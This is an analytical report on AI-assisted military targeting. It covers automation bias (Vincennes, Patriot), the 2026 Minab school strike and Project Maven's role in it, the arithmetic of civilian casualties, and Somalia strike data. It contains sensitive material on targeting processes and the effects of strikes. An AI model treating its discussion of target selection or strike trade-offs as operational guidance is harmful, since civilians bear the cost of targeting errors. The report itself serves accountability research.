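Kahn and colleagues present the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of distrust, but the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) complicates that reading. In it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis combat system as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a matter for human judgment. Aegis did provide accurate sensor data showing that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending.

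The crew's mistake had causes besides distrust. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history of the incident, an operator linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from a fighter on the ground. The captain later asked about the aircraft by its computer track number, 4474. By then the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the correct answer he received was about the jet. The 1988 investigators could not explain the reports that the airliner was descending, and *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis, treats the swapped numbers as one possible cause.

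The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than five minutes to decide. The chairman recommended that the ship's large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to work it out or rely on someone else's report.

Over-reliance on a machine also played a part that day. Cox reports that the commander of a nearby ship, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and gave off no signals typical of a fighter. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced Aegis radar, had better information, so he did not pass on his assessment.

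A clearer case of over-reliance came in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. They describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The crews were not solely at fault. Kahn and colleagues point out that when operators trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following their organisation's procedures, the error comes from the people who wrote the procedures.

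A general order to trust machines more might have helped the crew of Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. Crews need to know which outputs they can rely on. Aegis provided reliable altitude data but could not reliably identify the type of aircraft. A Maven user needs to know that a detection may be good evidence of a long object on a lorry but poor evidence that the object is a launcher.

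### How incomplete checking affects a target list

Over-reliance and distrust have different effects on a list of targets. In the earlier example, the model flagged 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. Suppose a careful reviewer removes 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. The table compares this reviewer with three others. The first accepts every flag. The second checks a random half just as carefully and accepts the rest. The third distrusts the software and rejects 99% of the false flags but also half of the true ones.

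| Reviewer | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Checks half the flags | 88 | 272 | 24% |
| Checks every flag | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Distrusts the software | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Checking half the flags raises precision by only 9 percentage points, compared with 48 for checking them all, because the unchecked half still contains about 248 ordinary vehicles. The reviewer would have to check about 92% of the flags before launchers made up half of the approved list. An officer who checks most proposals but approves the rest unchecked when busy may feel diligent and still approve mostly wrong targets.

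The distrustful reviewer's list is the most precise, but it leaves out 45 launchers that the model found. Raising the model's threshold involves the same trade-off. None of the four reviewers finds the ten launchers that the model never flagged.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kahn and colleagues emphasise training as the remedy. Their cadets made fewer errors, but they found no statistically significant link between a person's background in AI and following wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may come from military training, the kind of people West Point admits, or something else. The 9,000-person survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could even increase reliance by turning sceptics into overconfident beginners. Training on a particular tool's known failures, such as mistaking pipes for launchers, looks more promising, though none of these experiments tested it.

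Simply warning people that software makes mistakes may make them distrust its correct advice too. The Australian cadets had received such a warning, and correct labels did not noticeably help them, perhaps because the warning led them to ignore all the labels.

Showing test results has better support, since both the West Point cadets and Lushenko's officers trusted systems more when told they were well tested or precise. Overseers also want this information. Participants in the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues asked to see what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. But results from a missile base would mislead users viewing a public road, so a useful display would show the model's recent precision for the kind of object and terrain being viewed, and the number of cases used to calculate it.

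Explanations are riskier because they could make wrong advice more persuasive. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made people as willing to act on the software's advice as on an analyst's, which is an improvement if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs got users to verify the machine's output themselves.

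Sterz and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to require people to make their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. The West Point experiment used this remedy but did not test it, because every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. This may partly explain the low rates of automation bias, which could be higher among Maven users, who see the yellow box before they have formed a view. The remedy is plausible, but its effect will remain unknown until researchers compare these results with those of a second group that sees the advice first. A headquarters short of time might reserve the requirement for targets where a mistake would kill many civilians.

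Planting known errors would address the loss of vigilance most directly. If software is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees about one real error in every 50 proposals. Adding four planted errors to every 50 would make about one proposal in 11 wrong, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep checking. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make fewer errors of over-reliance with less consistent software supports the idea indirectly. During real operations, the platform would have to block any planted target from becoming a strike order, whatever the reviewer decided.

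Planted errors are already a proven way to measure over-reliance, since Kahn and colleagues deliberately gave wrong advice. A headquarters would need to plant a fair number of them, because a team that caught 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. Organisers could also test for omission by deleting the box around a known launcher and seeing whether anyone finds it, which the West Point design could not do.

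## The Minab school strike as a failure of the targeting chain

On the first morning of the war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in Iran's southern Hormozgan province, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and American records still listed it as military. Pentagon investigators have reportedly named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. The Pentagon has not published their findings, so most public information about the software's role comes from unnamed officials.

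### The attack and its toll

The attack came on Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iranian working week. The provincial governor put the time at about 10.45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran started, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at the time, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

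The most detailed public account of the attack comes from a fact-finding mission of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. The mission studied satellite images, videos and evidence of the munitions, and interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers Iran's repression of protesters. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on an activist site, describes the findings. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. The second hit the upper floor, where children had gone by then, and killed many of them. The mission identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was firing in this war.

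Other accounts give different numbers of missiles, partly because they count different things. The mission found seven detonation points across the school and the naval base combined. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports at least six precise strikes inside the base and one on the school. Just Security reports that three missiles hit "the compound" in rapid succession. An Associated Press investigation established only that at least one missile hit the school.

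The reported death toll ranges from 156 to more than 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Iranian officials have also given a figure of more than 175 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Another figure, 168, comes from Iranian state media. The Associated Press gives it as the total and another outlet as the number of children alone, so one of them has probably misread the original. The prosecutor's and the mission's counts are the most reliable, since they are later, itemised and differ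 by only one death.

The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a reprint of an Associated Press story. If so, the missiles went where the crew had sent them rather than straying from the base next door, and the mistake came earlier in the chain, when staff decided what the building was. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that is a separate question.

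### How the school stayed on the target list

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the naval base are part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post's review, which Newser summarises, dates the separation a year earlier. Either way, the school was separated from the base before Project Maven began in April 2017, so Maven cannot have caused the original error, which was already in the records.

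The signs of a school became clearer afterwards. A play area is visible in images from 2017. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) ("Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian primary school"), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, nobody had linked the tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but none updated the database.

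Press accounts often blame old imagery, and The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. Images that old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, when the fence had stood for three years and the play area and football pitch were already there. If the figure is right, staff could have doubted the target without a newer image. They either did not look closely at the images they had or looked at them with the label "military" already in mind.

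Accounts of the label differ too. Most describe a record that still listed the building as an IRGC facility. People familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. An outdated record would explain the IRGC label but not the factory label, because no account mentions the building ever having been a factory. The factory label would mean that someone had made a new mistake as well as failing to catch the outdated record.

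### MIDB and its delayed successor

The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the US Defense Intelligence Agency runs. It dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its information by hand. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number that lets every headquarters refer to the same place.

A catalogue of this sort has trouble with a compound that splits in two. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a commentary whose title alludes to the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, suggests that the whole naval compound had a single number. This is a guess, but it would help explain the strike. Builders can separate a school from a base in a few weeks, but until an analyst notices and edits the database entry, every planner who looks up the base also gets the school.

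The Defense Intelligence Agency is replacing MIDB with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which is meant to automate much of the updating. The replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Los Angeles Times also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official target database, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When reporters asked about the delay, the agency did not directly address it and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

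MARS, the modern replacement for MIDB, might not have saved the school. A newer database speeds up a correction only if the correction reaches it, and the 2019 note was in a separate tool. Connecting that tool to MIDB would have done more to protect the school than replacing MIDB without the connection.

Staff did not need better software to recheck the target list. If an analyst took two hours to compare a target's record with a recent image and search for the place online, checking 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day, would take 2,000 hours. Fifty analysts could do that in one working week, and US forces had planned the operation for months. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during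 two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. Finding 50 analysts may therefore have been difficult.

### The last checks before the strike

Target vetting is meant to catch this kind of error by testing whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The joint targeting manual presents vetting as a normal part of developing a target, while the Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder's summary, calls it optional. Both descriptions may be right if a command always reviews its own list but chooses whether to ask intelligence agencies for a formal check. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign.

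A final review before the attack offered a second chance to catch the error. Former military leaders told Albergotti that people recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and, if something looks odd, normally ask for a computer-vision comparison of older and newer images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab. The comparison could reveal a change, but it happens only after someone suspects one, and reviewers who had only the old record and no recent image had little reason to do so.

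Public sources would have given targeteers reason to question the target. The school had dozens of photographs of pupils online and appeared in Iranian business listings. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that imagery and initial intelligence are only the start of a targeteer's work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine.

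According to The New Arab, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said this led directly to the strike. If they are right, the system produced a warning that the record was old, though perhaps not that the building was a school, and people chose to go ahead.

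The decision is hard to justify by the need for speed, since the building would still have been there a week later. But a commander who wanted to hit hundreds of planned targets at once may have been reluctant to hold any of them back.

Central Command officers then produced the target coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data. In March, people briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established why the officers used outdated information or who had failed to verify it, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer. Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the target.

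### Who blamed the software and who did not

In the first weeks, critics suspected AI, and Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the inquiry was under way. On 18 March, Albergotti reported that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign rejected this suspicion. They blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists years ahead of a possible war. Albergotti himself argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can compare far more images and documents than people can.

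Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role. It cited officials involved in the unpublished inquiry, who named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as factors. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to these officials, military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

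Bloomberg's sources also said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target, according to 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. If both statements are accurate, the staff made an error of omission, believing that the software was doing a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

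That account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because in one, staff waited for warnings that never came, and in the other, officers bypassed warnings they had received. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a program other than Maven, or if senior officers switched off or ignored alerts that junior staff never saw. Better warnings would help if staff received none, but not if officers bypassed them.

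The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Trusting software too much is a human failing, so a person can blame the staff and still mention AI. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* blames AI in its title but lists several causes in the text. The accounts disagree mainly about whether Maven handled the target. Albergotti wrote that military AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed sites that analysts identified long ago. But a platform can also retrieve and rank old database entries without using a vision model. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* raised this possibility but doubted that AI was to blame.

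On balance, Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on this point. Its sources had taken part in the review and spoke more than six months after the strike, whereas Albergotti's sources spoke within three weeks, and some of them were describing how the military usually chooses targets. But all the sources were anonymous, and officials under investigation have a motive to shift some of the blame onto a contractor's software.

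On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, told a conference in India that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is a well-informed opinion, not new evidence. It doesn't conflict with Bloomberg's reporting, because Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered the strike. It is still unclear what the person who decided knew about the building.

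### Maven's part, link by link

According to Klare, senior US officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. Maven was therefore probably involved at Minab too, but that is weak evidence that it affected the outcome there, because it would also have been involved in the thousands of strikes on correctly identified targets.

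Only anonymous officials have said that Maven recommended the school site, that staff trusted the recommendation too much, and that they expected Maven to give warnings. No account describes what the reviewers saw on the screen, including whether it gave the date of the record. It is also not known how long anyone examined the target. The Decoder writes that the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not say that the school was one of them.

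Some of this may be impossible to recover. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, an official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. If the command still does not record whether AI was used in each strike, investigators have to rely on what staff remember.

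The table sets out what the available evidence suggests about AI at each link.

| Link | Did AI cause the error? | Did AI pass it on? | Did AI leave less time to catch it? | Could AI have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record still called the building military after the fence went up | No, the error is older than Maven | No | No | Yes, by comparing images |
| The 2019 note did not reach the database | No | No | No | Yes, if someone had connected the tool |
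| Later reviews changed nothing | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Probably, by comparing images or searching online |
| The site joined the first-day list | No | Yes, according to Bloomberg's sources | Possibly, since the work took minutes instead of hours | Only if someone had built in a check of the data |
| Officers bypassed the alerts | No | No | Unknown | A system did issue alerts, according to CNN's sources |
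| Someone approved the target | No evidence | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if someone had requested an image comparison |

No published account attributes the original error to AI. The best-supported criticism of AI's role is that Maven took a wrong entry from the database and returned it as a recommendation, which can make an old record look more credible than it is. An officer who reads a file from 2013 sees its age, but the same entry in a new priority list may look like a new judgment, even though nobody has re-examined the building.

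The criticism that AI left staff too little time to check targets is weaker for this one, because they could have checked it in the months before the war. Speed may still have mattered indirectly, because analysts who assemble a target list by hand have more chance to notice that a file is old.

The school would quite possibly have been hit without Maven, because planners working by hand would have used the same database, and the naval base was a high priority. The Belgrade embassy bombing shows that people can make almost the same mistake on their own. But a slower process might have produced a shorter first-day target list, and if the strike had been left for the second week, there would have been more time for someone to notice the playground.

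Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the error is plausible but untested. The clues at Minab are easy to see for anyone who knows that the building is a school. A useful system would have to pick out the school from thousands of other sites without flagging most of them. If 10 of 1,000 listed sites had become civilian, and software flagged nine of those along with a tenth of the other 990, staff would have 108 sites to examine. At two hours each, this would take 216 hours, a day's work for 27 analysts, instead of the 2,000 hours needed to check every site. The tenth civilian site would remain on the list unflagged, and staff might check it less carefully than before because the software had passed it.

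### Inquiries without a published finding

Officials involved in the inquiry said that some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to 凤凰网, and one of CNN's sources said that officials understood the mistake within days. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible. President Trump had by then blamed Iran, and on 24 June he again said, "I don't think it was us."

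In March the Pentagon gave the main investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Central Command received the results in April, but an official told CNN that the causes needed more examination because the mistakes went back years. The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. That description is hard to reconcile with the images of a fence and a separate entrance. Cooper also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which is the closest any senior official has come to a public admission.

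A separate intelligence review stalled. Damage assessment after a notable strike normally has three stages, and in the third the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the available information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN, reports that staff finished the first two stages within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One source said the third stage could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undercut the president's claims and its director lost his job.

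Central Command also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, although officers still choosing targets in Iran could have used them. An analyst who doesn't know that a label was ten years out of date has no special reason to check the list for other outdated labels.

More than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings on 13 July, and the Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times, received no reply, and published its report in September without any American records. It attributed the strike mainly to failures to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

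On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Pentagon's own findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly complete for months. As of early December, the department does not appear to have released it.

### Central Command's changes to Maven

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. It made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

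These changes match the failures that officials have described. Checking public information could have turned up the school's website. A check for inconsistencies could have flagged that a site labelled "military" had a playground. Staff who expected Maven to flag old data would now have some reason to do so. But the military has not published any test of the new checks, so outsiders cannot tell how many civilian sites the checks would find or how many false alarms they would raise.

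The Pentagon could test the new checks simply by running them on the first-day target list as it stood on 27 February and seeing whether they flag the school. The test should include other sites whose use has changed, because engineers who know about Minab could easily build a system that flags the school but few other sites like it.

If CNN's sources are right, officers bypassed the alerts they had, and they could bypass additional alerts just as easily. Maven could instead stop a flagged target's card from moving to the next column until a named person had explained in writing why the strike should go ahead. Central Command has not said publicly whether its new rules require anything like this.

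The other gap is that Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence records in MIDB. Pentagon officials stress that it does not add or remove targets by itself. This caution is reasonable, because software that could rewrite records might mislabel a school as a base or a base as a school. But it means an analyst has to enter each correction in MIDB. If nobody does, a warning in Maven has the same weakness as the 2019 note, because planners who take the record directly from MIDB will not see it.

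## Whether AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm

A single strike like the one at Minab cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting kills more or fewer civilians overall than targeting without it. Supporters expect it to kill fewer. When journalists asked Palantir about civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven arrived there, a spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Very little public data is available to test that claim.

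### How better software could spare civilians

Supporters argue that software helps staff identify targets correctly, shows them where civilians are, and frees time for checking. They say commanders use the better information and extra time to cancel or change strikes that would have killed civilians.

Past mistakes give some support to the point about identification. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study by the American research organisation CNA, examined thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how military operations had harmed civilians. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops there. A map showing the threat, the civilians and the troops together could have warned the pilot. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*,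 cites an Air Force finding that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to a mistaken strike in Kabul in August 2021. AI might have helped less in that case, because a vision model would have had the same poor video.

Better identification protects people whom forces would otherwise mistake for a target, but not a family living beside a real launcher. To protect that family, a commander needs to know who is nearby, and Pentagon staff have begun to add such information to the Maven Smart System. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a "civilian environment layer" for the map that headquarters use, designed for targeting and intelligence staff as well as civil affairs officers. If staff keep the records current, this layer is an improvement on a separate file that goes unread.

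The best figure on time saved comes from the same report, which says that an AI assistant connected to Maven cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in a 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise. The report does not give an error rate. It says the saved time freed staff for "other tasks", which may not have included more checking.

The argument that AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm is hardest to support where it depends on restraint, which software cannot supply. On 17 April 2025, US forces bombed Ras Isa, a Yemeni port that received humanitarian aid. Planners did not need AI to know that people would be working there. The Pentagon later accepted that the attack had killed 80 civilians. Most of them were port workers, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian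 casualties.

Better information can also lead commanders to approve strikes they would once have refused. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalled that early in the war in Afghanistan a four-star general had to approve every bomb. Deptula said that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. The article suggests that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate and so reassure commanders that they can limit the harm. Some strikes that commanders now reject as too uncertain would then go ahead, so the number of strikes would rise, even though each might be well founded.

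The software's effect on civilian harm depends partly on what commanders use it for. Inside Story, reviewing Manson's history of Maven, concludes that the programme's founders mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm with AI, and blames its recent mistakes on a deeply flawed process for choosing targets. This suggests that AI could reduce civilian harm but may not do so while that process stays the same.

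### The volume effect

The expected number of civilian deaths is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of deaths per strike. If a force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, 40 civilians die. If software then halves the average to 0.2 but the force strikes ten times as often, the total rises to 200. To keep it at 40, the software would have to cut deaths per strike by 90%.

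An accuracy figure alone cannot settle whether AI protects civilians, because one campaign can be twice as precise as another and still kill five times as many people.

AI could reduce civilian deaths per strike and still raise the total, but only if it increases the number of strikes. The war in Gaza is the strongest evidence that it can. Just Security reports that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in its previous wars there. In those wars, the military ran out of known targets, and software that keeps proposing new ones largely removes that limit. With four times as many targets, deaths per target would have to fall by three-quarters to keep total deaths from rising. But Israel's leaders also had different aims in this war, so AI does not explain the whole increase.

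Elsewhere, something other than the supply of targets may limit the number of strikes. In Iran, Maven could apparently prepare far more targets than US forces struck. If a force intends to hit every site on a fixed list of 500, faster software only makes the strikes happen sooner.

Supporters can also object that the multiplication leaves out lives saved. Destroying a launcher before it fires at a city may save more civilians than the strike kills, and a strike on one building may replace an artillery barrage on a whole street. These benefits could outweigh a higher total, but there has to be evidence that the extra strikes produced them. The launcher argument is also much weaker for extra targets that posed no imminent threat.

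### Somalia before and after Maven

Only one public analysis compares civilian deaths before and after Maven's arrival in a country. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven reached the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, along with deaths per strike and ratios calculated from them.

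| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

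The increase in risk per strike could also be due to chance. The reported fractions fit about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Shabibi states there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the figures support this. The figures do not show that Maven caused the increase, and the investigation does not claim that it did. It lists other causes, including a change in the rules.

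In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced the earlier standard of near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes preceded Maven by about nine months. The "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser rules that covered the whole "after" period. A fairer test would compare only March to December 2017 with the period after Maven arrived, although that would leave few strikes to count.

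Strikes were also increasing before the software arrived. Archived reporting in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

A change in where the strikes fell could produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of strikes on remote camps harm civilians and 30% of strikes near villages do. If the share of strikes near villages grew from 36% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 14% to 20% with no change in accuracy. These percentages are invented, but the published totals do not rule out such a shift.

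The counts are uncertain. Horn Diplomat describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Witnesses who see a bomb fall may not know whose aircraft dropped it. *Appendix A* (2023), which draws on Airwars' data, lists 329 likely US strikes against al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245.

Reports of civilian deaths also keep arriving years later. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) put Airwars' minimum count of civilian deaths from all US strikes in Somalia since 2007 at 71. The newer analysis has a minimum of 104 for only four of those years. Airwars may have counted different categories of strike, but the comparison between periods would change if researchers later found more evidence about one than the other. In 2025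 Africa Command also accepted that a strike near El Burr in April 2018 had killed a teenage boy, as well as the woman and child whose deaths it had already acknowledged.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to measuring Maven's effect on civilian harm. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so the analysis compares two periods rather than strikes with and without AI. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the early software because they found it useless, which suggests that some of the 153 strikes, and perhaps many, were carried out without its help. This weakens both the claim that Maven raised the death toll and any claim that it kept the toll from rising further.

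The early models' accuracy was low enough to cause concern. Manson reports that the first generation found objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. Somalia was not new terrain for the models, which had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If officials tested unproven software there because fewer people would notice mistakes, there were also fewer people to record the results.

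A similar analysis of recent years would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December.

### The vehicle at Barisha and a student in Iraq

Individual cases can show how AI might lead to a death, but not how often it does. In 2019, for example, helicopter fire hit a vehicle near Barisha, Syria, about 300 metres from the raid on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven had reportedly detected the vehicle. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The military rejected the claim of their friend Barakat, who survived and says all three were farm labourers.

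Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026. According to Manson, the attack probably would not have happened without the software, because nobody else had seen the vehicle. Better detection led to two civilian deaths by giving a commander under pressure another target, if Barakat is telling the truth, but it may have protected soldiers if the military's account is right. A more accurate vision model would still have marked the vehicle in either case.

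Investigators could not even establish whether AI was involved in one fatal strike in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify them. One of the strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

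Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, and none examined the technology used in choosing the target. The military could therefore count every death correctly without learning how its software affected civilian harm.

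### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

In August 2022 the Department of Defense began a programme to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Its plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes planned measures such as mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing risks in depth before an attack. The department also set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised commands.

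The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. The department missed its deadline for every objective. Also in February 2025, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but commands had already lost staff, and the Army had stopped funding the database meant to hold reports of civilian harm.

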